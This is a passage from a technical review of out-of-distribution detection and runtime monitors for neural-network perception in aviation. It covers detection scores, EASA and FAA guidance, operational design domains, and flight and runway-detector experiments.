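They did not run the same test on ensembles, and the argument is weaker for whole networks. Enough data will determine the weights of a single linear layer, and therefore its predictions on every input. But two deep networks, like Aguilar and colleagues' candidate functions, can agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so more data from the training distribution won't necessarily remove that disagreement.

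Another remedy is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of OOD data with that label. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then classified bottles and cans as "other", because they resemble cups, but misclassified hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Engineers can use this method if they know roughly what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

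Combining features with logits by adding the Mahalanobis distance to the top-probability score improved the detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

### Larger models and newer scores

Larger models with broader pretraining detect new classes better. In Li and colleagues' tests, the FPR@95 of the top-probability score on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83% for a ResNet-18 to 56% for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. On plants and animals, it fell from 74% to 45%. A network trained on varied data tends to learn more features, including some that distinguish classes outside its label set.

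Even for the largest model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle. Part of the improvement from pretraining arose because some of the most successful models had trained on the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so their training data already included the supposedly new classes.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Average detection performance across 21 detectors improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly. It also found that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training pictures, compress the features and make familiar and OOD inputs overlap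 more.

Newer scores have also improved results. The logit of the predicted class depends only on the part of the features that points in one direction, so *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) scores the rest of the features separately. It checks whether this remainder points the same way as the average remainder of training pictures in the predicted class, and adds the result to the usual energy score. The table gives AUROCs for three of the paper's five networks and averages over all five.

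| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 71.0% |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 77.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.727 | 75.6% |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 59.2% |

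The improvement shows that features can contain useful information that the logits leave out. Even with it, well over half of OOD inputs are still accepted on average. The nearest-neighbour score's result was 0.448 partly because it had only about 1% of the ImageNet training pictures available. With all of them, its AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.778.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of OOD data. In the ImageNet results of *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ReAct accepts 17% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist but 78% of the pictures in SSB-Hard, whose classes are new but closely resemble ImageNet's. The much simpler top-probability score does slightly better on SSB-Hard, accepting 74%.

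### Confidence as a sign of errors

Li and colleagues criticize the use of these scores to detect inputs from another distribution. But label uncertainty is directly relevant to detecting errors, because a network that assigns similar probabilities to two classes is more likely to predict the wrong one. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the top probability separated a CIFAR-10 network's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.93.

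Krumpl and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, again using the 56 versions of ResNet-50. GRAM, the third score in the table, compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training data.

| Score | Correctly classified against misclassified familiar pictures | Correctly classified familiar pictures against OOD | Misclassified familiar pictures against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
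| Top probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

An OOD benchmark combines the last two columns, and on that measure the nearest-neighbour score beats the top probability, but only because it accepts more of the familiar pictures that the network gets wrong.

A monitor meant to stop errors should reject both misclassified familiar pictures and pictures of new classes, so the last column doesn't matter for it. The monitor's AUROC is a weighted average of the first two columns. If both kinds of error are equally common, the average is about 0.88 for the top probability, 0.76 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.70 for GRAM. The top probability is highest in both columns, so it comes first whatever the proportions. A monitor using it would still accept the dog in the three-class example, because the network gives its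 wrong answer a high probability.

### Naming detectors by the data they use

Dario and colleagues propose reserving the term "OOD monitor" for methods that don't use the network's features or outputs. Under their terminology, all four scores in the three-class example would be OMS monitors, although researchers developed or promoted them for OOD detection.

Detection scores computed from the classifier depend on the classifier as well as the picture. For example, retraining the classifier on the same data can change a picture's energy score, but not its brightness.

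The proposal divides OMS monitors into four groups. Feature-based methods include the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, confidence-based methods include the top probability and energy, and uncertainty-based methods include ensembles. Consistency-based methods check whether the outputs make sense together, for example by flagging a detected object that vanishes in one video frame and returns in the next. Under the proposal, researchers should always evaluate OMS monitors by whether the network's outputs are correct, not by whether the inputs are ID or OOD.

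The new names describe the data a method uses, not necessarily what it detects. GRAM would be called an OMS monitor because it uses the network's features, but on familiar pictures it does no better than chance at separating the network's correct answers from its errors. An engineer who followed the testing rule would discover this, whereas an ordinary OOD benchmark would make GRAM look like a good choice.

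For OOD monitors in the narrower sense, the difficulty is detecting new classes. Brightness and similar properties can reveal fog or a faulty camera, but a picture of a new class may have ordinary brightness. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting new classes from the input alone requires a method complex enough to interpret the content. In practice, that probably means a second network with its own features. If its training never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, it could miss the dogs too.

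## What safety authorities ask for

Engineers who add a monitor to a network often have a regulator in mind, and research papers sometimes present a regulator's guidance as binding. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), for example, refers to "a critical requirement" in a framework from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's aviation safety rules. The framework is guidance that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed. EASA has also published a joint research report and a set of proposed rules. The report and the guidance define "out of distribution" differently.

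### Why an assessor wants a monitor

Before a new system can enter service, its manufacturer has to give the authority a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. If the system contains a neural network, the evidence includes an accuracy test, which supports conclusions only about inputs from the tested distribution. An assessor can inspect the test data before approval but not the pictures that the camera will take afterwards, so the manufacturer has to assume that these will come from the same distribution. A runtime monitor checks this assumption during operation and warns the crew not to rely on the network when the assumption no longer seems to hold.

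*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumption in detail. It comes from a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, carried out in 2020 and 2021. According to its disclaimer, the report gives no binding advice.

The report starts from the operational space, which consists of all the inputs that the system can receive under its specified operating conditions, together with their probabilities. The accuracy guarantee depends on three assumptions:

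- The engineers have identified the operational space correctly.
- The training and test data are independent samples from it.
- The inputs in service are independent samples from it too.

Cima and colleagues use OOD detection to check the third assumption. They call an input OOD if it does not fit the distribution that engineers derived from the system's requirements. Most researchers compare new inputs with the training data, but in this approach the training data must also fit the requirements.

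A monitor in service can't make up for a mistake in the first assumption. If the engineers left a kind of weather out of their description of the operational space, a monitor based on that description will have the same gap. The second assumption can also fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Cima and colleagues recall a story, which they call folklore, about a network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to recognise the time of day. Suppose half of its training pictures showed tanks and half were taken in the morning. Each figure looks reasonable alone, but if all the tank pictures were taken in the morning, the network can succeed without recognising a tank. Engineers would have to check the two properties together to discover this.

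### Monitoring a network that looks for other aircraft

The report's main example is a camera system that warns of nearby air traffic. A network draws boxes around aircraft in each video frame, and a conventional tracking program links the boxes from successive frames into tracks. Cima and colleagues propose three kinds of monitor for the system.

The first compares operating parameters, such as altitude, speed, time of day and location, with the values engineers expect from the requirements. The second measures image quality through properties such as brightness and contrast. It can do this separately for each part of the picture, because a black helicopter may stand out against the sky but disappear against a dark hillside. The third uses a more complex program, possibly another network, to detect differences that the other two miss.

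All three avoid testing the full image. A colour image of 512×512 pixels contains 786,432 values, and many statistical tests work badly with that many. Engineers therefore convert each image x into a much shorter list of numbers, π(x), and test that list. If π(x) does not follow its expected distribution, the images do not follow theirs. But the test can miss images that fall outside the expected distribution. If π(x) contains only brightness and altitude, for instance, a picture of an unknown type of aircraft can pass.

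Adjusting the images before they reach the network does not solve this problem. Software can brighten a dark picture to a normal average brightness, but the result may still contain less detail than a picture taken in good light. Cima and colleagues point out that this only moves the abnormality to another property, which the monitor may not be tracking.

Safety authorities ask engineers to estimate how often OOD data would get past the monitor, which could be very demanding. Suppose one picture in a thousand comes from outside the operational space, and the safety case allows the monitor to accept at most one such picture per million pictures overall. The monitor may then miss only one OOD picture in a thousand. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent OOD pictures, similar to those that will occur in service, without a single miss. By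 comparison, the CORE score's average FPR@95 in benchmarks was 59%.

### What an unreported failure costs

Safety engineers begin an assessment by listing the ways a system can fail and rating how serious the consequences would be. In aviation, the ratings, from least to most severe, are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Cima and colleagues did this for two versions of the traffic detector, one that advises a pilot and one that is part of a fully autonomous aircraft. The table shows their ratings for a complete loss of traffic detection.

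| Loss of traffic detection | With a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unreported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, the same loss is rated minor if the crew knows about it but major or hazardous if they do not. The ratings for wrong guidance follow the same pattern. This is the report's clearest reason for wanting a monitor, since a warning makes the failure less serious even though it doesn't repair the detector.

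The ratings depend on assumptions about the crew. A reported loss is rated minor because the crew is expected to look out for traffic and to have a written procedure for this case. The analysis also assumes that pilots stay as alert with the system as without it.

The same table indicates how serious needless rejections are. If a monitor wrongly switches off a working detector and alerts the crew, the effect is close to that of a reported loss. This is minor in the version of the system with a pilot who can look out of the window, but hazardous in the autonomous version when another aircraft is approaching.

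Detecting unfamiliar conditions also matters for the tracking program. It can tolerate occasional mistakes by the network, but many tracking methods assume that mistakes in different frames are independent. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames on average. If the misses are independent, it will miss the aircraft in five given frames in a row only once in 100,000 cases. But if the misses all come from one encounter in ten, in which the background is unfamiliar, the network will miss the aircraft in every frame of that encounter. Cima and colleagues expect such runs of errors where training data are scarce or the task is especially hard.

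The public version of the report leaves out the fault tree, which would show how individual failures combine, and the assurance levels assigned to each part. Readers outside the project therefore can't see how reliable the OOD monitor had to be.

### Why a monitor can't replace other evidence

Cima and colleagues note that EASA does not recognise ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, as an acceptable means of showing compliance. The standard describes a design in which a complex program controls the aircraft while a simpler, thoroughly tested monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to an equally well-tested recovery program. A manufacturer might hope to provide less evidence about a neural network if a monitor can catch the network's failures.

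One experimental system steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway as it taxis, using a neural network to find the line in camera images. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if an OOD detector flags the images as unusual. The system's designers did not trust the OOD detector enough to rely on it for safety.

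Cima and colleagues accept that such designs can work but raise several objections. Stopping may be a poor way to recover if the aircraft is on an active runway. Recognising danger may be as difficult as the original task, in which case the monitor would need to be as complex as the network. It might then be better to put that effort into the network. Switching between programs can cause unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without making them less frequent.

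In the proposed design, the OOD monitor is part of the main function. Engineers would analyse it with the same kind of statistics as the network, and would assign a high assurance level to the network, the tracking program and the monitor together. The assurance level determines how much evidence the manufacturer must supply. Adding a separate safety monitor would not lower that level.

### The operational design domain

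EASA gives more detailed guidance in its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person who can always override them. The guidance applies to networks that stop learning before approval. One of the paper's examples is a visual landing system from Daedalean, which has the same purpose as the landing camera.

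The Concept Paper distinguishes two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain applies to the whole system and resembles the lists of conditions that aviation engineers already write. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the machine-learning part, by which EASA means the model plus the hardware and software immediately around it. EASA adapted the term ODD from a standard on automated driving. The ODD has to be more detailed than the operational domain because engineers use it both to choose training data and to monitor inputs in service.

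The ODD gives a range and a distribution for each operating parameter. It can also specify how parameters depend on each other. For the landing camera, for example, it could allow darker pictures at dusk than at noon. A dark picture taken at noon could then fall outside the ODD even though its brightness and time of day are each within range.

The glossary defines several terms that researchers often treat as equivalent. The table illustrates them with a landing camera whose ODD allows only daylight and has no parameter for snow.

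| Term | EASA's definition, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | A runway at night |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | A runway under snow |
| Out of distribution | From a different distribution than the training data | Pictures from a later year with a different camera |
| Inlier | A wrong value that happens to lie inside the ODD | A height in feet recorded as metres |

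A monitor that checks the ODD parameters can detect the night picture but not the snow, because a novelty by definition satisfies every parameter the engineers wrote down. They can add a parameter for snow only after someone has noticed the problem by other means.

EASA defines OOD very broadly. It adds that data collected at a different time from the training data, and perhaps in different conditions, are likely to be OOD. By that standard, many ordinary pictures taken in service would be OOD.

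In its definition of robustness, EASA's Concept Paper lists out-of-distribution (OOD) cases among the adverse conditions in which a system should maintain its performance. It does not recommend rejecting all OOD cases. Its objectives for monitoring refer to the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD) and do not use the term "out of distribution".

### The monitoring objectives

EASA numbers its objectives and addresses most of them to the applicant, the company seeking approval. The table lists the objectives on monitoring and the response to it.

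| Objective | Subject | EASA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Confidence | "an indication of the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent output" |
| EXP-05 | Inputs | "within the specified ODD boundaries (both in terms of input parameter range and distribution)" |
| EXP-06 | Outputs | "within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" |
| EXP-07 | Confidence during operation | "within the specified operational level of confidence" |
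| EXP-08 | Recording | "in the list of data to be recorded" |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions | "procedures for handling possible outputs of the ODD monitoring" |
| EXP-19 | Warning the user | "to take appropriate corrective action in a timely manner" |

All seven use the word "should". EXP-05 is the only one about monitoring inputs, and it covers both ranges and distributions. A system can check a single picture against a range as soon as the picture arrives, but it needs many pictures to tell whether they follow a distribution.

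Suppose the ODD specifies that the landing camera's lateral path angle is spread evenly between −3° and 3°. An angle of 2.9° is within the range, so a check of that picture finds nothing wrong. A single landing within the range can't show that the distribution has changed, but a group of landings can. In 30 independent landings, about ten should have an angle of more than 2° to either side. If 25 do, the distribution has almost certainly changed, since this would otherwise happen less than once in a million such groups.

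EXP-05 therefore supports a check of each input as well as a slower check of the population. It sets no limit on how many unsuitable inputs a monitor may miss or how many suitable ones it may reject. For some objectives, including EXP-07, EASA describes a way to comply that it expects to accept. It describes none for EXP-05, so an applicant has to propose a method and justify it.

EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern the network's outputs, which can be wrong even when the input is inside the ODD. But the confidence check in EXP-07 can't replace the input check. Cima and colleagues warn that a modern network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, and that the uncertainty estimates a network learns to produce are meaningful only for in-distribution data.

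Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it. Under EXP-18, training and procedures should explain how to act after an alert. Neither prescribes a particular fallback. For the landing camera, the procedure might be for the pilot to use another instrument or break off the approach. An accurate warning a few seconds before touchdown might come too late to meet EXP-19.

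EASA also wants companies to follow the system's behaviour over longer periods. Under Objective EXP-09, companies should keep recordings that let people explain afterwards what the system did. The recordings should show when a deviation from the expected behaviour occurred, how severe it was and which inputs and outputs preceded it. They should also reveal trends. One of EASA's examples is inputs drifting from the original assumptions about the ODD in a way that would affect how well the network generalises.

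Monitoring evidence is still needed after the first approval. The Concept Paper applies objectives EXP-04 to EXP-09 to four kinds of later change: a new installation, a new application, a new development environment, and new hardware or software to run the network. A manufacturer that moves an approved landing camera to another aircraft would have to consider these objectives again.

### From guidance to rules

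The Concept Paper can affect a project before it becomes law, because EASA already bases special conditions for individual projects on the paper's objectives, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially refuse aircraft applications whose machine-learning part includes hardware or software at levels A or B, the two strictest assurance levels.

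Some binding requirements will come from the EU AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024 and amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Its provisions take effect in stages. According to a document from the Council of the EU, most of the rules on high-risk systems are set to apply from August 2026 and August 2027.

In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the Act's requirements for such systems. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, meant to cover the aviation fields named in the Act and to prepare for others. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements do not depend on any particular technology. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, states that the work builds on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so the monitoring objectives are a likely starting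 point for later rules.

The plan also includes changes to the rules for individual fields, from aircraft design to air traffic control and ground handling. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work, but not a second.

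The documents so far differ in status:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CoDANN II | Project ended in 2021, current version 2024 | Research report |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, applied in stages |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |

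EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft of Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. An objective like EXP-19, which relies on a user to take corrective action, can't work the same way without one. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the current phase of EASA's programme, which includes the rulemaking, continues until 2027.

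A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two organisations that develop technical standards for aviation, is preparing an industry standard. The standard was still unfinished when EASA published Issue 02. EASA said then that it would use progress on such standards to complete its descriptions of acceptable ways to comply.

EASA's conference paper also suggests questions that other countries' authorities could ask applicants, including how they will detect and manage declining performance and data drift after deployment. This question concerns tracking over time, and the paper does not specify a detector for individual inputs.

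### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications and intends to develop broader standards from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, summarise seven principles from the FAA's 2024 roadmap. They include using existing safety processes where possible, starting with less critical functions, and treating networks that have finished learning differently from those that continue to learn in service. In their summary, the FAA does not ask for a detector of unfamiliar inputs or for performance tracking in any of the seven principles.

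The FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence needed for each project. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's operational design domain (ODD), training data and test results, and the FAA approved a document setting out how this evidence could meet the existing rules.

The project was a deliberately easy first case. The network only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice, so an error has limited consequences. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers could presumably run to get correct answers for as many test inputs as they need. They have no such algorithm for finding a runway in a photograph, so the evidence that was enough for the altitude adviser may not be enough for a landing camera.

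## Monitoring operating conditions, training data and model errors together

EASA wants applicants to write requirements both for monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) and for detecting OOD inputs. Engineers collect training data to represent the ODD, but checking one boundary isn't enough because the two can differ. The ODD is a written list of conditions, while the boundary of the training data depends on which examples engineers could get.

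*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine-learning system used during take-off. Its ODD covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. The engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the network to sea level and above. A take-off below sea level is therefore inside the system's ODD but outside the network's data. Engineers later find that heavy cargo aircraft in service exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so a normal take-off can also lie outside the written ODD.

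Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured how far the two boundaries can differ. They tried to reconstruct an ODD from recorded operating states alone. Each recorded state i has a function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at that state and falls towards zero with distance. The method combines these functions into a single score:

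α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A state x counts as inside the reconstructed ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set so that about 10% of new states like the recorded ones would fall outside. They applied the method to the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs they already knew. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the known ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings missed large areas of the ODD. Half of the test states were spread evenly over the whole parameter range, so an aircraft in service would probably be in those areas less often than the test states were. The researchers also warn that a condition can be common in the recordings and still be unsafe, in which case the reconstructed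 ODD includes it.

### The world, the ODD and the model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw these boundaries as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. It contains the ODD, C, which in turn contains M, the part of the ODD that the model covers. M has gaps, labelled B. Their example is a road-sign detector for cars sold in Europe.

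| Region | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W outside C | Inputs the system is not meant to handle | A Chinese road sign |
| C outside M | Permitted inputs that the training data barely cover | A rare European sign with few training pictures |
| B, the gaps in M | Inputs the network failed to learn | A sign sacrificed when engineers tuned training for the best overall score |
| The rest of M | Inputs the network has learned | A common speed-limit sign |

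The first three rows call for different checks. A satellite receiver can detect that the car has left Europe. Detecting the rare sign requires comparing it with the training data. The sign in region B may look familiar, so the best chance of catching it is to detect some irregularity in the network's behaviour. Yet Hodge and colleagues describe all three as OOD, the Chinese sign with respect to the ODD and the other two with respect to the model. Guérin and colleagues would call the sign in region B out-of-model-scope (OMS). For a car designed to drive anywhere, C is the same as W, so the first row no longer applies and checking the ODD offers no protection.

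The diagram shows the model entirely inside the ODD, but real training data can extend beyond it. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the original runway collection, or 64%, fell within the landing system's ODD. In the other 4,344, the aircraft's position or angle was outside the planned approach. A detector fitted to the whole collection would treat these images as normal, although they fall outside the ODD.

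### From written conditions to image properties

The runway ODD comes from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Most of its conditions are geometric. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway and no more than 4° to either side, with further limits on its angle of descent, yaw, pitch and roll. Engineers can use geometry to translate these conditions into image properties, because the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length determine where the runway appears in the picture. The runway must also have standard markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must not be lined up with more than one runway.

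The final condition is clear daylight without adverse weather. Cappi and colleagues added it because their image generator could not simulate bad weather or a realistic night. They later gained access to a flight simulator that can simulate both, and called the restriction obsolete. Bougacha and colleagues have since changed the ODD again, narrowing the approach and allowing airports with several runways.

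"Clear daylight" has no exact equivalent in pixels. Cappi and colleagues suggest replacing weather conditions with ranges of contrast and brightness, but say that engineers must justify the translation. For instance, a clear approach over dark forest could look darker than a hazy approach over snow, so a brightness limit strict enough to exclude dusk might exclude the clear image but not the hazy one. They also propose listing what the picture should contain. The runway's outline and main markings should be there, the colour of the surrounding land should not matter, and cars or a central divider suggest a motorway. The list has to change with distance, because the markings are invisible from several kilometres away.

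Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example also includes what EASA calls a novelty, an input that the ODD fails to exclude because it lacks a parameter. The ODD specifies altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number. The network then receives a Mach number within the specified range and gives a response meant for another situation. Kaakai and colleagues suggest also checking the output, which helps if the wrong response falls outside the permitted output range.

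In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose a safety requirement that every input the detector accepts should lie inside the domain that people specified. In their example, a car may operate only in Munich, but a standard detector is unlikely to notice from the images that the car is in another German city, so it would accept inputs from outside the domain. They recommend specifying the domain through features that can be analysed in images, such as weather. Another solution is to use a different sensor, such as satellite navigation, which can easily distinguish Munich from Hamburg.

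*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* describes a tool that Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built to convert a written ODD into monitoring rules for sensor data. In one of their tests, the ODD gave altitude limits of 20 and 50 metres above the ground, but the flight log recorded height above sea level in millimetres, so somebody had to supply the conversion. Cloudiness and "urban environment" are harder to monitor because no sensor measures them directly. One option is to define such conditions through quantities that sensors do measure, such as droplet size and rainfall rate for light rain. If the necessary sensor is missing or fails, the monitor cannot determine whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, and the network cannot be used safely.

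A general-purpose AI model might recognise such conditions from the picture. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 that accept both images and text, using 2,320 road pictures, each labelled with the most prominent of 232 conditions. The best model named the labelled condition in 73% of the pictures. For weather, the figure ranged from 32% to 77% across the four models. On a second collection, with fewer and more common categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled objects, but 18% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a monitor in a moving car but useful for checking routes in advance, though stronger models have appeared since the ones they tested.

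### A monitor for an air taxi's camera

Torens and other colleagues at the German Aerospace Center also worked on a monitor that checks both operating conditions and image properties, and tested it in flight. Their paper *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) is about an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A small object detector looks for people in pictures from a downward-facing camera. The team used a drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

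| Sub-monitor | Permitted values | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 m above ground | How large people appear in the picture |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Early tests at these speeds gave clear pictures |
| Camera angle | Up to 10° from vertical | Estimate of how far the drone tilts in flight |
| Position | Four overlapping areas of an airfield | Uniform, familiar background |
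| Brightness, saturation, entropy, edges | Fixed limits, plus limits fitted to the training pictures | Image quality and similarity to the training data |

Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are, and the team used it as a substitute for contrast. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, so it can be operating normally while the network is outside its ODD. Most of these limits were based partly on engineering judgement. For the limits fitted to data, the team modelled how each image property varied over the training pictures and excluded the extremes, where training examples were few. They describe the cut-off as a trade-off, because stricter limits should improve the accepted outputs but make the detector unavailable more often.

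The team made twelve flights and deliberately broke at least one limit on altitude, speed or camera angle in six of them. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 pictures by hand. Across all the labelled pictures, 74% of the detections were correct and the network found 51% of the mannequins. For the pictures taken inside the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%.

This is good evidence that the limits separate easy conditions from difficult ones. But some of the test flights were far outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°, so an air taxi on a normal approach would gain less from the monitor. The two percentages also don't measure how much the monitor reduces availability, because they exclude mannequins that the network correctly found in the discarded pictures. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Missing a person is the dangerous failure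 because the aircraft would land, and a check of altitude and speed can't prevent the network from missing someone.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 in the blurred pictures and at least 0.1 in the others. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The result covers only one fault and depended on measuring the one property that the fault affected.

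When the monitor rejects a picture, a warning light comes on for the pilot, who still sees the camera image and can decide whether to abort. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test an automatic response.

### Three monitors on the runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the same four image properties in an experiment that combines three kinds of monitor. Each picture passes through them in order:

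1. **The ODD monitor** checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of the planned approach.
2. **The OOD monitor** rejects the picture if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
3. **The OMS monitor** examines the network's internal values after it has drawn its boxes. It rejects the output if these values fall outside the ranges observed for correct detections in training.

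The team took the aircraft's exact position from the image generator's records. In flight, the position would have to come from satellite navigation and other sensors. At the shortest permitted distance, about 150 metres from the aiming point, the 4° limit corresponds to a sideways offset of only about 10 metres, so a position error of a few metres could change the ODD monitor's decision.

Three measures, which Guérin and colleagues had proposed earlier, describe the results:

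safety gain = errors rejected / all images

residual hazard = errors let through / all images

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / all images

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate, which was 20.2% on the 2,212 test images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others and gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

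| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
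| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors and reduced the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since the combined safety gain is fairly close to 12.7%, the sum of the separate gains.

But the three monitors also rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of about 8.2%, so only a small part of the 9.7% came from picking out images with errors. A pilot relies on the accepted boxes, and the error rate among them (last column) fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone achieved most of that improvement, at about a fifth of the availability cost.

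The ODD monitor's weak results are surprising because the team had removed images outside the approach limits from the network's training data, yet the network did about as well on them as on images inside the limits. It was wrong on 22% of the roughly 450 images the monitor rejected, compared with 20% of the images inside the limits, and with so few images this difference could easily be chance. Many of the rejected images may have been only slightly outside the limits, in which case we can't infer much from the experiment about how the network would perform on an aircraft far off course.

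The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. If each of its four limits excludes the most extreme 1% of the training images, as in the paper's example, together they should reject no more than about 4% of images like those in training. The much higher rate suggests that limits fitted to images of 22 runways do not fit images of 79 new runways well. Here too, the network was wrong on only about 21% of the rejected images, so images outside the limits were hardly more difficult for the network.

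The network was wrong on 24% of the images that the three monitors together rejected and 18% of those they accepted. Under the rule for rejecting a group of inputs, following the monitors is better than accepting everything only if an error is at least 3.2 times as bad as a needless rejection. If an error is more than 4.6 times as bad, rejecting everything is better still. For a landing aircraft the ratio is probably much higher, so this network needs a lower error rate before monitors of this quality can make it useful.

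### Corrupted images

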